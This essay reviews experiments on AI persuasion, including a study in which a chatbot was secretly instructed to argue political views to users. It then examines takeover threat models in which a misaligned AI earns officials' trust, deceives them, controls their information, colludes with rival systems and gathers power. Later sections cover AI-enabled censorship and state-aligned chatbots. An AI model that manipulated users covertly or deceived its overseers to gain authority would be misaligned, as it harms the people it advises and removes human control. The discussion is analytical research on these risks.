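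Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effects on attitudes and on signing, and they conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. The best method for getting people to sign, at 23.7 points, let the model mix several tactics, including asking people for small commitments and helping them plan when and how they would act.

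That conclusion should be treated with caution because it comes from comparing versions of the chatbot, of which there were 15 in the first experiment and only eight in the second. With eight data points, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The tactics also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. An exploratory analysis, which is more informative, found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Much of the effect on behaviour was therefore mobilisation, which means getting sympathetic people to do something they had not got round to. A political movement would value that ability highly, but it is different from the ability to make people want what they previously opposed.

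The contest with human experts also tested whether people could be persuaded to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experts were canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI raised it by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The donation and the petitions both asked very little of people. None of these experiments showed that a ten-minute chat can make people risk their jobs, join a militia or hand over control of something important.

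### How long the effect lasts

Most of these measurements took place minutes after the conversation. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions in the contest with human experts faded within ten months. In a longer follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments replied. Among the conversations that could be compared, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14 per cent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new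 decision about donating.

Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up. Preregistering means publishing a study's plan in advance, so that nobody can choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The 14 per cent figure is also imprecise, since dividing the ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a range of about 3 to 26 per cent. Even so, it is fairly clear that one conversation has only a small effect after several months, and that someone who wanted to keep a population believing something would have to persuade people repeatedly.

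### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A company that owns a popular chatbot could try to persuade the same people repeatedly. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, but a company could presumably be more subtle.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried the subtle version on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and paid people to use it for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. Then they divided the participants at random:

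- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, inside the final survey.

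The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up.

After eight weeks, stealth persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (interval almost exactly zero to 0.069). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Here it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so opinions shifted by about a twentieth of a point. The single open conversation moved opinions roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.305 to 0.412), or half a point.

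Velez and colleagues also estimated how persuasion would shift a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month if people voted as they had answered the survey. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9) for one openly persuasive conversation.

Users of the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not use it any less during the eight weeks.

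### Why the answers differ so much

The obvious explanation is that basic income hardly ever came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers gave everyone a daily news item on the economy and some suggested topics for conversation. Even then, 40 per cent of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. Presumably more would have missed it without the news items and suggested topics, and if they hadn't been paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

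But rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, the average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Missing half the audience would then account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of about five among people who did receive an argument.

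The weakness of the message probably explains part of that remainder. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open one. The stealth sentences also appeared during a conversation about something else, so people had little reason to dwell on them.

Timing also matters, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the survey, the stealth argument's effect on those it reached was about 0.14 standard deviations, double the overall figure but still only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive because these people were not a random group, but it fits with the fading in the other studies. The tenfold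 gap would therefore probably have been smaller if the researchers had measured both effects a month later.

A smaller experiment on the same platform helps separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of a topic rarely coming up. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. They secretly told it to defend social media's effects on mental health to some participants and to give others a balanced account. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and by nine weeks after the instructions ended the effect was too small to detect. Hidden persuasion can therefore work reasonably well for a while, as long as people are already discussing the relevant topic.

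How often that happens in real life depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and almost 6 per cent concerned politics and social issues more broadly. A chatbot trying to influence an election would have few chances to bring it up naturally, and the users who gave it those chances would probably be people who follow politics closely and are hardest to persuade.

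If a company made its chatbot push harder, people would notice. Participants rated the open conversation more than a standard deviation higher than a neutral chat on both bias and obvious persuasion, but rated the stealth chatbot only about an eighth of a standard deviation higher. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in the answers.

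### Reach matters as much as persuasiveness

An illustrative calculation shows how reach, effect size and persistence combine. Imagine a country of 10 million people where a persuader gets 5 per cent of them, or 500,000 people, into an open conversation, as a large campaign might. If the effect is 21 percentage points, the campaign changes 105,000 minds. If only 14 per cent of the effect lasts several months, 14,700 of those minds remain changed. A company that reached all 10 million people through a chatbot they already use would change 100,000 minds with an effect of just 1 point.

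So a very weak influence on everybody can match a strong influence on a few. In this example, the two are equal when the open campaign reaches a little under 5 per cent of the population, before any fading. A company with daily access to its users could also renew its influence as it faded, which a campaign that gets one conversation per voter cannot do.

This calculation is rough because the country and the 5 per cent are invented, the 14 per cent comes from a different study on different issues, and the interval around the 1-point effect includes zero. At the top of that interval the company would change 370,000 minds, and at the bottom its efforts would backfire. A shift of 100,000 votes could easily decide a close election, but the other 9.9 million people would not have changed their minds, so the company would be far from controlling what the country believes.

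### What the field experiment leaves untested

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which people's views should be easy to change. They would expect even smaller effects on abortion or immigration, where people have firm views and hear from both parties. The effect is less clear for a subject that is entirely new to people, such as a sudden crisis in which they turn to the chatbot first.

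The models could also have been stronger. Most participants used only the default, DeepSeek V3.2, and 28 per cent tried the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 at least once. The researchers steered the chatbot with only a paragraph of instructions. They did not give it slanted sources or train the models for persuasion, although post-training was one of the most effective methods in the 2025 experiments. None of this work establishes whether persuasion has an upper limit.

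Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use the same assistant. Hearing more arguments did not persuade people more within the experiment, but the number they heard varied little. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those whose conversations had offered the fewest. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. We therefore don't know how long the stealth effect lasts.

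Trust may be the largest difference between this study and real life. Participants earned $4 a week, had used the chatbot for a month before the arguments began, and had read a consent form that mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information. Someone who confides in an AI companion every night and takes its advice about marriage and money is in a very different position. Participants who trusted the chatbot more did seem to change their views more (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance.

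Participants in all five studies could read a newspaper or ask a friend about anything the chatbot told them, so the studies don't measure how far people's opinions would move if the persuader also controlled those sources.

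## Could an AI system gain power over humanity by persuasion?

People who doubt what a chatbot tells them can check it against a newspaper or ask a friend. This protection weakens if the same system also sorts their email, summarises the news and advises the friend. Some writers on AI safety think a misaligned AI could gain power this way, through people who have good reason to trust it.

The argument starts from a claim about motives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI agents much more intelligent than people, if they had the wrong objectives, would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. Power, like money, helps with almost any goal. Persuasion might be one way to get it:

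1. Politicians, officials and executives adopt an AI system for much of their daily work.
2. The system gives good advice, so they learn to trust it.
3. It uses that trust to influence a few decision-makers on a few important questions.
4. They transfer money, authority or control of infrastructure to the system, or to people who act for it.
5. By the time anyone objects, people can no longer take these things back.

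Each step depends on the ones before it. If every step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 33 per cent chance of happening. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be about 3 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the likelihood of each step. The evidence for adoption and trust is much better than the evidence for any later step.

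### Trust earned by good advice

An essay on an AI safety forum, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines a busy politician who ignores her AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapses, and the AI helps her recover. Later it tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff, a think-tank report and emails from constituents all seem to confirm this, but their information all traces back in some way to the same AI. She has no particular reason to doubt the claim, since the AI has told her surprising things before and been right.

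The politician believes her AI because doing so has served her well. The essay argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman making a pitch. In the experiments on persuasion, by contrast, a stranger or an unfamiliar chatbot argued about a policy for a few minutes.

The essay deliberately describes a pessimistic case. It assumes that AI systems outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It also assumes that developers can't easily correct these systems, that different systems cooperate with one another, and that nobody has taken precautions.

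The essay argues that governments have already started adopting AI, in reply to the objection that they will do so too slowly for any of this to happen. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and promised leading models "on every unclassified and classified network". Political staff already use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. This is good evidence of adoption, but asking a system to summarise a bill is far from letting it decide whom to dismiss.

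Evidence also suggests that people trust AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who received advice rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing, by 0.91. But donations were similar across the groups, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

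This counts only weakly against the argument, because nobody had told the AI to push for a particular amount. It mostly went along with the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It affirmed what people were planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for humans, and participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them also found the adviser less manipulative. Some of people's trust in AI may therefore depend on its agreeing with them. If so, a system would risk that trust whenever it pressed for something its users didn't want.

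*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when an adviser misleads people. The researchers paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Most participants had a partner, either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People working alone got 70.2 per cent of answers right. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people got 62.4 per cent right with a human partner and 55.1 per cent with Claude.

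Claude misled people more than paid humans did, but participants still got most of these questions right. They also became warier. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. After participants had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise, while human persuaders saw no such drop.

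The comparison with the politician is imperfect because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, while the politician's AI is nearly always right. Neither experiment tested whether trust built over months of good advice would survive a rare deception.

### Why a few people could be enough

A system seeking authority might need to persuade only a minister or a chief executive who can commit a budget or approve a contract, whereas an advertiser or a political party has to influence many people. The system's arguments would not have to be irresistible. The politician essay claims only that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a loyal adviser, and says it probably could not convince them that 1+1=3.

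People are often stubborn about beliefs they have reasons to reject, but the essay argues that officials will have strong reasons to believe the AI whatever it tells them, because it is their most competent adviser, their colleagues believe it, and officials who stop to question it will fall behind those who don't. The AI can also present almost any request as good for a politician's voters or her re-election. According to the essay, a habit of actively checking claims is the hardest to exploit of the influences on belief it lists, but few officials are likely to have one.

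A deceptive adviser also has an advantage if it needs to succeed only once while people have to catch every attempt. Suppose the politician spots 90 per cent of harmful recommendations and learns nothing from spotting them. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 per cent. But Liu and colleagues found that people do learn, and a government that caught its AI in a serious deception might stop using it, so the system might get only one or two attempts.

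*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, argues from history that modest powers of persuasion could win control of a country, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did it with human abilities. A superintelligent AI could therefore find ambitious people and help them gain power, and a dictator who owed it his position could order people to build whatever the AI needed. The essay presents this route as a minimum that history has already shown to be possible, and argues that an AI would probably find quicker ones.

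The essay argues that even if dictators had to work within limits set by others, they had enough power for the purpose. Stalin, for example, got the atomic bomb. It also argues that even if dictators were mostly lucky, an AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did, and could back several people at once. It adds that dictators have had an unusually strong desire for power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans long before carrying them out. This suggests that they pursued power deliberately and did not gain it just by luck.

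This last point is weaker than it seems. Suppose that one person in 50 million becomes a dictator, that one in a thousand has a dictator's ambition, and that every dictator comes from this ambitious group. An ambitious person is then a thousand times more likely than the average person to become a dictator, but the chance is still only one in 50,000. Expert help from an AI would improve those odds, but nobody knows by how much. Dictators have also relied on parties, armies and violence, so their careers are poor precedents for a takeover by persuasion alone.

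The essay argues that an AI could find human helpers, citing "AI psychosis", in which people have damaged their own lives under the influence of chatbots. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. It also suggests that the leaders of AI companies would be the most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and control systems that a large part of the world uses. This makes them valuable targets, but there is no evidence that they are easy to persuade.

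### Would people see through it?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), believes that people are much harder to fool than these essays imply. In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that humans would have evolved to ignore one another if listening had usually harmed the listener. In his view, people can safely accept so much information because they check what others tell them and whether the source deserves trust, which he calls "open vigilance".

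Some of Mercier's evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people who are confident of a wrong answer to a logical puzzle change their minds when they hear a good argument. He also says that fake news makes up at most 2 or 3 per cent of the information on social networks, and that most of its readers are political extremists who already agree with it. He thinks people's usual mistake is to reject accurate information, as when they refuse vaccines.

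Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he knew little about language models. One of his main reasons was that people have very little attention to spare. The internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so a thousand more will make no difference. He also thinks people rely on reputation, and listen to sources that have something to lose if they are wrong.

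These are good reasons to doubt that AI propaganda could take over a country, but they are less reassuring about an AI that officials trust as an adviser. Scarce attention doesn't protect an official who consults the system all day. And if vigilance leads people to trust sources that have proved reliable, a politician who believes her AI after a year of good advice is being vigilant in the way Mercier describes, but she is wrong to treat that record as evidence about the system's goals.

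Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests another way that vigilance could fail. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, and one who helps patiently usually means well. A language model can produce fluent, patient answers easily, so these qualities, though real, are little evidence that its advice is sound. The model also has no visible interest in being believed, unlike a salesman, whose commission puts customers on their guard.

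This hypothesis concerns AI that developers have designed to be useful, and Maynard leaves deliberate manipulation aside. The high trust that Maier and colleagues measured is consistent with it, but donations did not change, which shows that people can trust an adviser without obeying it. Maynard also notes that people have learned much of their vigilance, as they learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century. They may learn to judge AI too, if its mistakes are visible enough.

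Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that writers have exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but disputes Mercier's claim that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. Both points can be true, because a swindler who fails with most people can still make a living from the rest. This would help an AI that could choose among hundreds of officials more than one that needed to persuade a particular minister.

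### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Mercier also agreed with his interviewer that AI persuasion might reach its limit not far above the most charismatic humans. A commenter on the "slightly-super" essay gives a possible reason. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably brought human persuasion much closer to its limit than human mathematics. The same commenter is unsure, because language models already argue well and could improve with further training. Another commenter points out that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. Someone replies that an AI could instead convince a charismatic person to help it.

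In a contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached debaters matched the AI once it had to write at human length and speed, which is some evidence of a limit to how persuasive AI can be. This offers little reassurance in practice, because AI systems in real use don't have those restrictions.

More importantly, even if there is a limit to what an AI can do in one conversation, it could still gain influence over time. Human advisers with ordinary powers of persuasion have sometimes gained great influence over rulers by being useful and always present. Such a limit would rule out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, but neither essay's argument depends on an AI that persuasive.

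Governments have always had human advisers who exaggerate the importance of their own field or push a political agenda, and democracies have survived them, which also offers some reassurance. They survived partly because ministers weighed most of the evidence themselves and no adviser could work for every minister at once. An AI system could advise thousands of officials at the same time, and ministers might stop weighing the evidence if events moved too fast for them to follow.

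### Rival advisers and independent checks

Another objection to the politician essay is that someone will expose the lie. The essay replies that people can hold false beliefs for a very long time despite attempts to correct them, and gives the example of tobacco executives who maintained that smoking was safe. An AI that chooses what a politician reads could also leave out the correction or summarise it unfairly. The tobacco example partly supports the objection, since the executives had money at stake and the public did eventually learn the truth, but many people had died by then. A correction that took decades would be useless against a deception whose results nobody could reverse.

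A competing AI might expose the lie sooner. Mercier similarly argues that newspapers find it hard to get away with a serious falsehood when a town has several of them. The essay presents competition as the main reason for hope but argues that it is probably not enough. The rival system might share the first one's goals or gain something by cooperating with it, and even an honest rival might not have access to the evidence. If the two did argue in front of the politician, she might trust neither, or side with whichever she already preferred. Some AI safety researchers hope to make such arguments useful through "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. According to the essay, this might help in some situations.

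This argument depends on rival systems cooperating, and the essay leaves open how likely that is. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to show that a competitor's product deceives its users. But systems trained in similar ways may share the same faults without any agreement between them.

In the comments on the "slightly-super" essay, one reader expects power to spread more evenly if AI makes everyone persuasive, because more people could then compete for influence. Another replies that the machinery is so expensive that a small group might own it and use it to stay in power.

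Institutions also defend themselves with rules that stop any one person from making a dangerous decision alone. Legislatures vote on budgets, auditors examine accounts, and courts hear both sides. On the submarine B-59, two officers were ready to use a nuclear torpedo, but a third refused.

Rules like these work best when people make mistakes independently. Suppose that three officials must approve a transfer of authority, and that a deceptive AI has a 10 per cent chance of misleading each of them. If their judgements are independent, the chance that it misleads all three is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same report from the same system, the chance could be as high as one in ten, the same as if only one official had to approve.

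The essay's proposals would help keep judgements independent. It recommends that governments avoid giving a single AI large stores of memory shared between departments, and that they place systems with conflicting goals where they can report on one another. It also recommends that outside researchers test models for truthfulness and publicise any lies they find. The essay warns that careful organisations could lose out to those that simply trust their AI. This is plausible for companies in a race, but less so for courts and auditors, which don't compete in the same sense and which the law can require to work slowly.

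### What must follow persuasion

The experiments don't show whether an AI system could persuade people to hand over authority, because they required so little of participants. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which studied AI influence on financial choices among other things, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between fictional funds.

People might hand authority to an AI system without any persuasion, because it does the work well. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the route to catastrophe he considers most likely begins with people using AI extremely widely. If organisations delegate most decisions to AI for ordinary commercial reasons, a misaligned system may never need to deceive anyone about a particular request. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* accordingly leaves open whether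 persuasion is a separate threat or just one example of the difficulty of aligning AI.

People who hand power to an AI can usually take it back, for example by dismissing an adviser, cancelling a contract or cutting off the electricity. One reader of the "slightly-super" essay therefore asks what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but could not run a civilisation without humans. Another reader answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could do human work, and then take over.

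People disagree about how long that would take. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a conversation about "self-sustaining" AI between the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra defines it as AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour, and thinks it could arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that much of the knowledge needed to make computer chips is in the heads of the people who make them, so if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by experiment.

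To cause human extinction, an AI system would need a way to kill everyone. If its goals required it to keep running afterwards, it would also need to do without human workers, so on Lee's estimates this outcome is probably decades away. Humanity could permanently lose power sooner, because a system that still depended on human labour could rule through people who enforced its decisions. It would have to keep those people loyal and stop everyone else from organising against them for as long as it needed them.

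## Could a ruler use AI to make control of information permanent?

An AI system that still needed human workers would have to keep them loyal, as human dictators have always had to do. A dictator relies on soldiers, censors and party officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may turn against him. If AI did their work and also stopped everyone else from organising, he might keep power much longer than any dictator so far. Some writers fear that such a regime could cover the whole world and never end.

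Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential, even with billions of people still alive. It would not have to last forever. In a passage reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord counts a regime that people eventually escape as an existential catastrophe if humanity is by then much more likely to die out or collapse than to flourish. The same is true of a regime that lasts until an outside force destroys humanity. If people came out of it with humanity's potential fully intact, Ord would call it a dark age.

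A tyranny that lasted a few decades would probably be a dark age. A longer one would have more time to use up those chances or to meet a disaster it could not handle, so the danger depends heavily on how long a regime could last.

### Why past regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan made the first full case for this danger in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan argues that totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. People resist, so these governments need police terror, a single party, an official ideology, and control of the media, the army and the economy. The Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes together killed more than 100 million civilians.

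None of the three regimes stayed totalitarian for long, but Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev began reforms that ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

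Reformers could rise this far because the party contained people who had privately lost faith in it. Caplan attributes much of this loss of faith to outside examples. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk. A worldwide regime would avoid both problems, because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

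Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects economic failure as a cause, though many people would include it. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

Three regimes are limited evidence for this conclusion. Caplan admits that the small number of cases is the main obstacle, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as about one observation. North Korea also suggests that a regime can survive succession, since power there has passed from father to son twice without liberalisation.

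### Replacing officials, or reading their minds

If Caplan is right, AI would prolong a dictatorship mainly by keeping reformers out of its leadership. He suggested that future regimes might use brain scans to find secret sceptics, or extend the leader's life to make succession rare. 80,000 Hours adds that machine learning may soon improve lie detection, which would help a regime hire only true believers.

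A lie detector would have to be very accurate to rid a regime of secret reformers. Suppose that 100 of a regime's 10,000 senior officials are secret reformers, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of loyal officials. It would flag 90 reformers and 495 loyal officials. If the regime purged everyone flagged, about 85 per cent of those purged would be innocent. Ten reformers would remain, and one in the right job may be enough to bring about reform. The regime would also struggle to improve the detector, because it could confirm that an official was disloyal only if he confessed or acted disloyally.

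A ruler could instead try to rely on fewer officials. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours, lists lie detection, social manipulation, sensors everywhere and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could make totalitarianism "robust". Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with obedient machines would not face that risk. He could even order an AI system to keep enforcing his policies after his death and to block any successor who wanted to relax them. This would be the most direct answer to the problem of succession, but nobody has built such a system. It would have to apply his instructions to situations he never imagined, with nobody left to correct it. A system that could restrain all his successors might also be able to remove him.

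AI might also ease the hermit's dilemma. A closed country that could automate research would need foreign ideas less, and one that could automate labour would depend less on its people's work and goodwill. But its rivals would have AI too, so it would still have to keep up with them.

### Cheap surveillance and silence

Caplan expected better surveillance to make dissent easier to root out but not to make totalitarianism last longer. Even without it, the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The regimes he studied changed from the top, whereas most of the evidence on AI and political control concerns ordinary citizens.

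The best-documented case is China, which Caplan considers authoritarian but no longer totalitarian. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They found that AI now does much of the country's online censorship, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned content within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller firms, which makes compliance cheaper for everyone. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors indicate that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, though the researchers expect that need to shrink.

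AI also makes it affordable to monitor groups that were once expensive to watch. Few commercial developers have a reason to build good models for Uyghur or Tibetan, so the Chinese state supports this work itself, for the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. Ryan and colleagues also describe AI in policing, courts and prisons, including systems that recommend sentences. In *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, a CNN report on the same research, Yeung mentions the use of AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods.

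The largest effect of cheap monitoring could be self-censorship. Suppose someone makes 20 critical remarks online in a year and human censors read one message in a hundred. The censors have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the remarks. If software reads everything, the chance is close to 100 per cent, and a cautious person will stop making such remarks. Ryan and colleagues did not measure how much AI has increased self-censorship, so the size of this effect is unknown.

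Censorship can protect a regime even if nobody believes its propaganda. Imagine a factory where 60 of 100 workers would strike if they knew that at least 50 others would join them. They strike if they can talk freely, but if a censor deletes every mention of a strike, each may think he is almost alone, and nobody acts, although nobody has changed his mind. Earlier research on Chinese censorship fits this account. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that censors have often left even harsh criticism of the government online while removing posts that could help people act together. Since the effect of a persuasive conversation mostly fades within months, it may be easier for a ruler to keep people from finding one another than to keep them convinced.

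### Chatbots that follow the state's line

People increasingly ask chatbots about politics, which gives governments another channel of information to control. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

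Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the other five between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

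The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse or more cautious in general. The model that refused least came from a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. But Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by changing only the place names and the word for the government in otherwise identical requests. All the requests concerned lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. The results in English were:

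| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise (59.7 per cent) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6 per cent). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. One would expect this pattern from a censor who worries more about collective action than about criticism, but Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether it comes from regulation, training data or safety training. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other places was much smaller, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing.

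A Chinese citizen who distrusts these models might try a foreign one, but state media can influence foreign models too. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with material the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

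Waight and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a freely available model, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. They could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of cases. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

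The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more favourably chatbots tended to describe the government in the local language. This is only a correlation, and people in countries with a less free press may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. The problem may be worst in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

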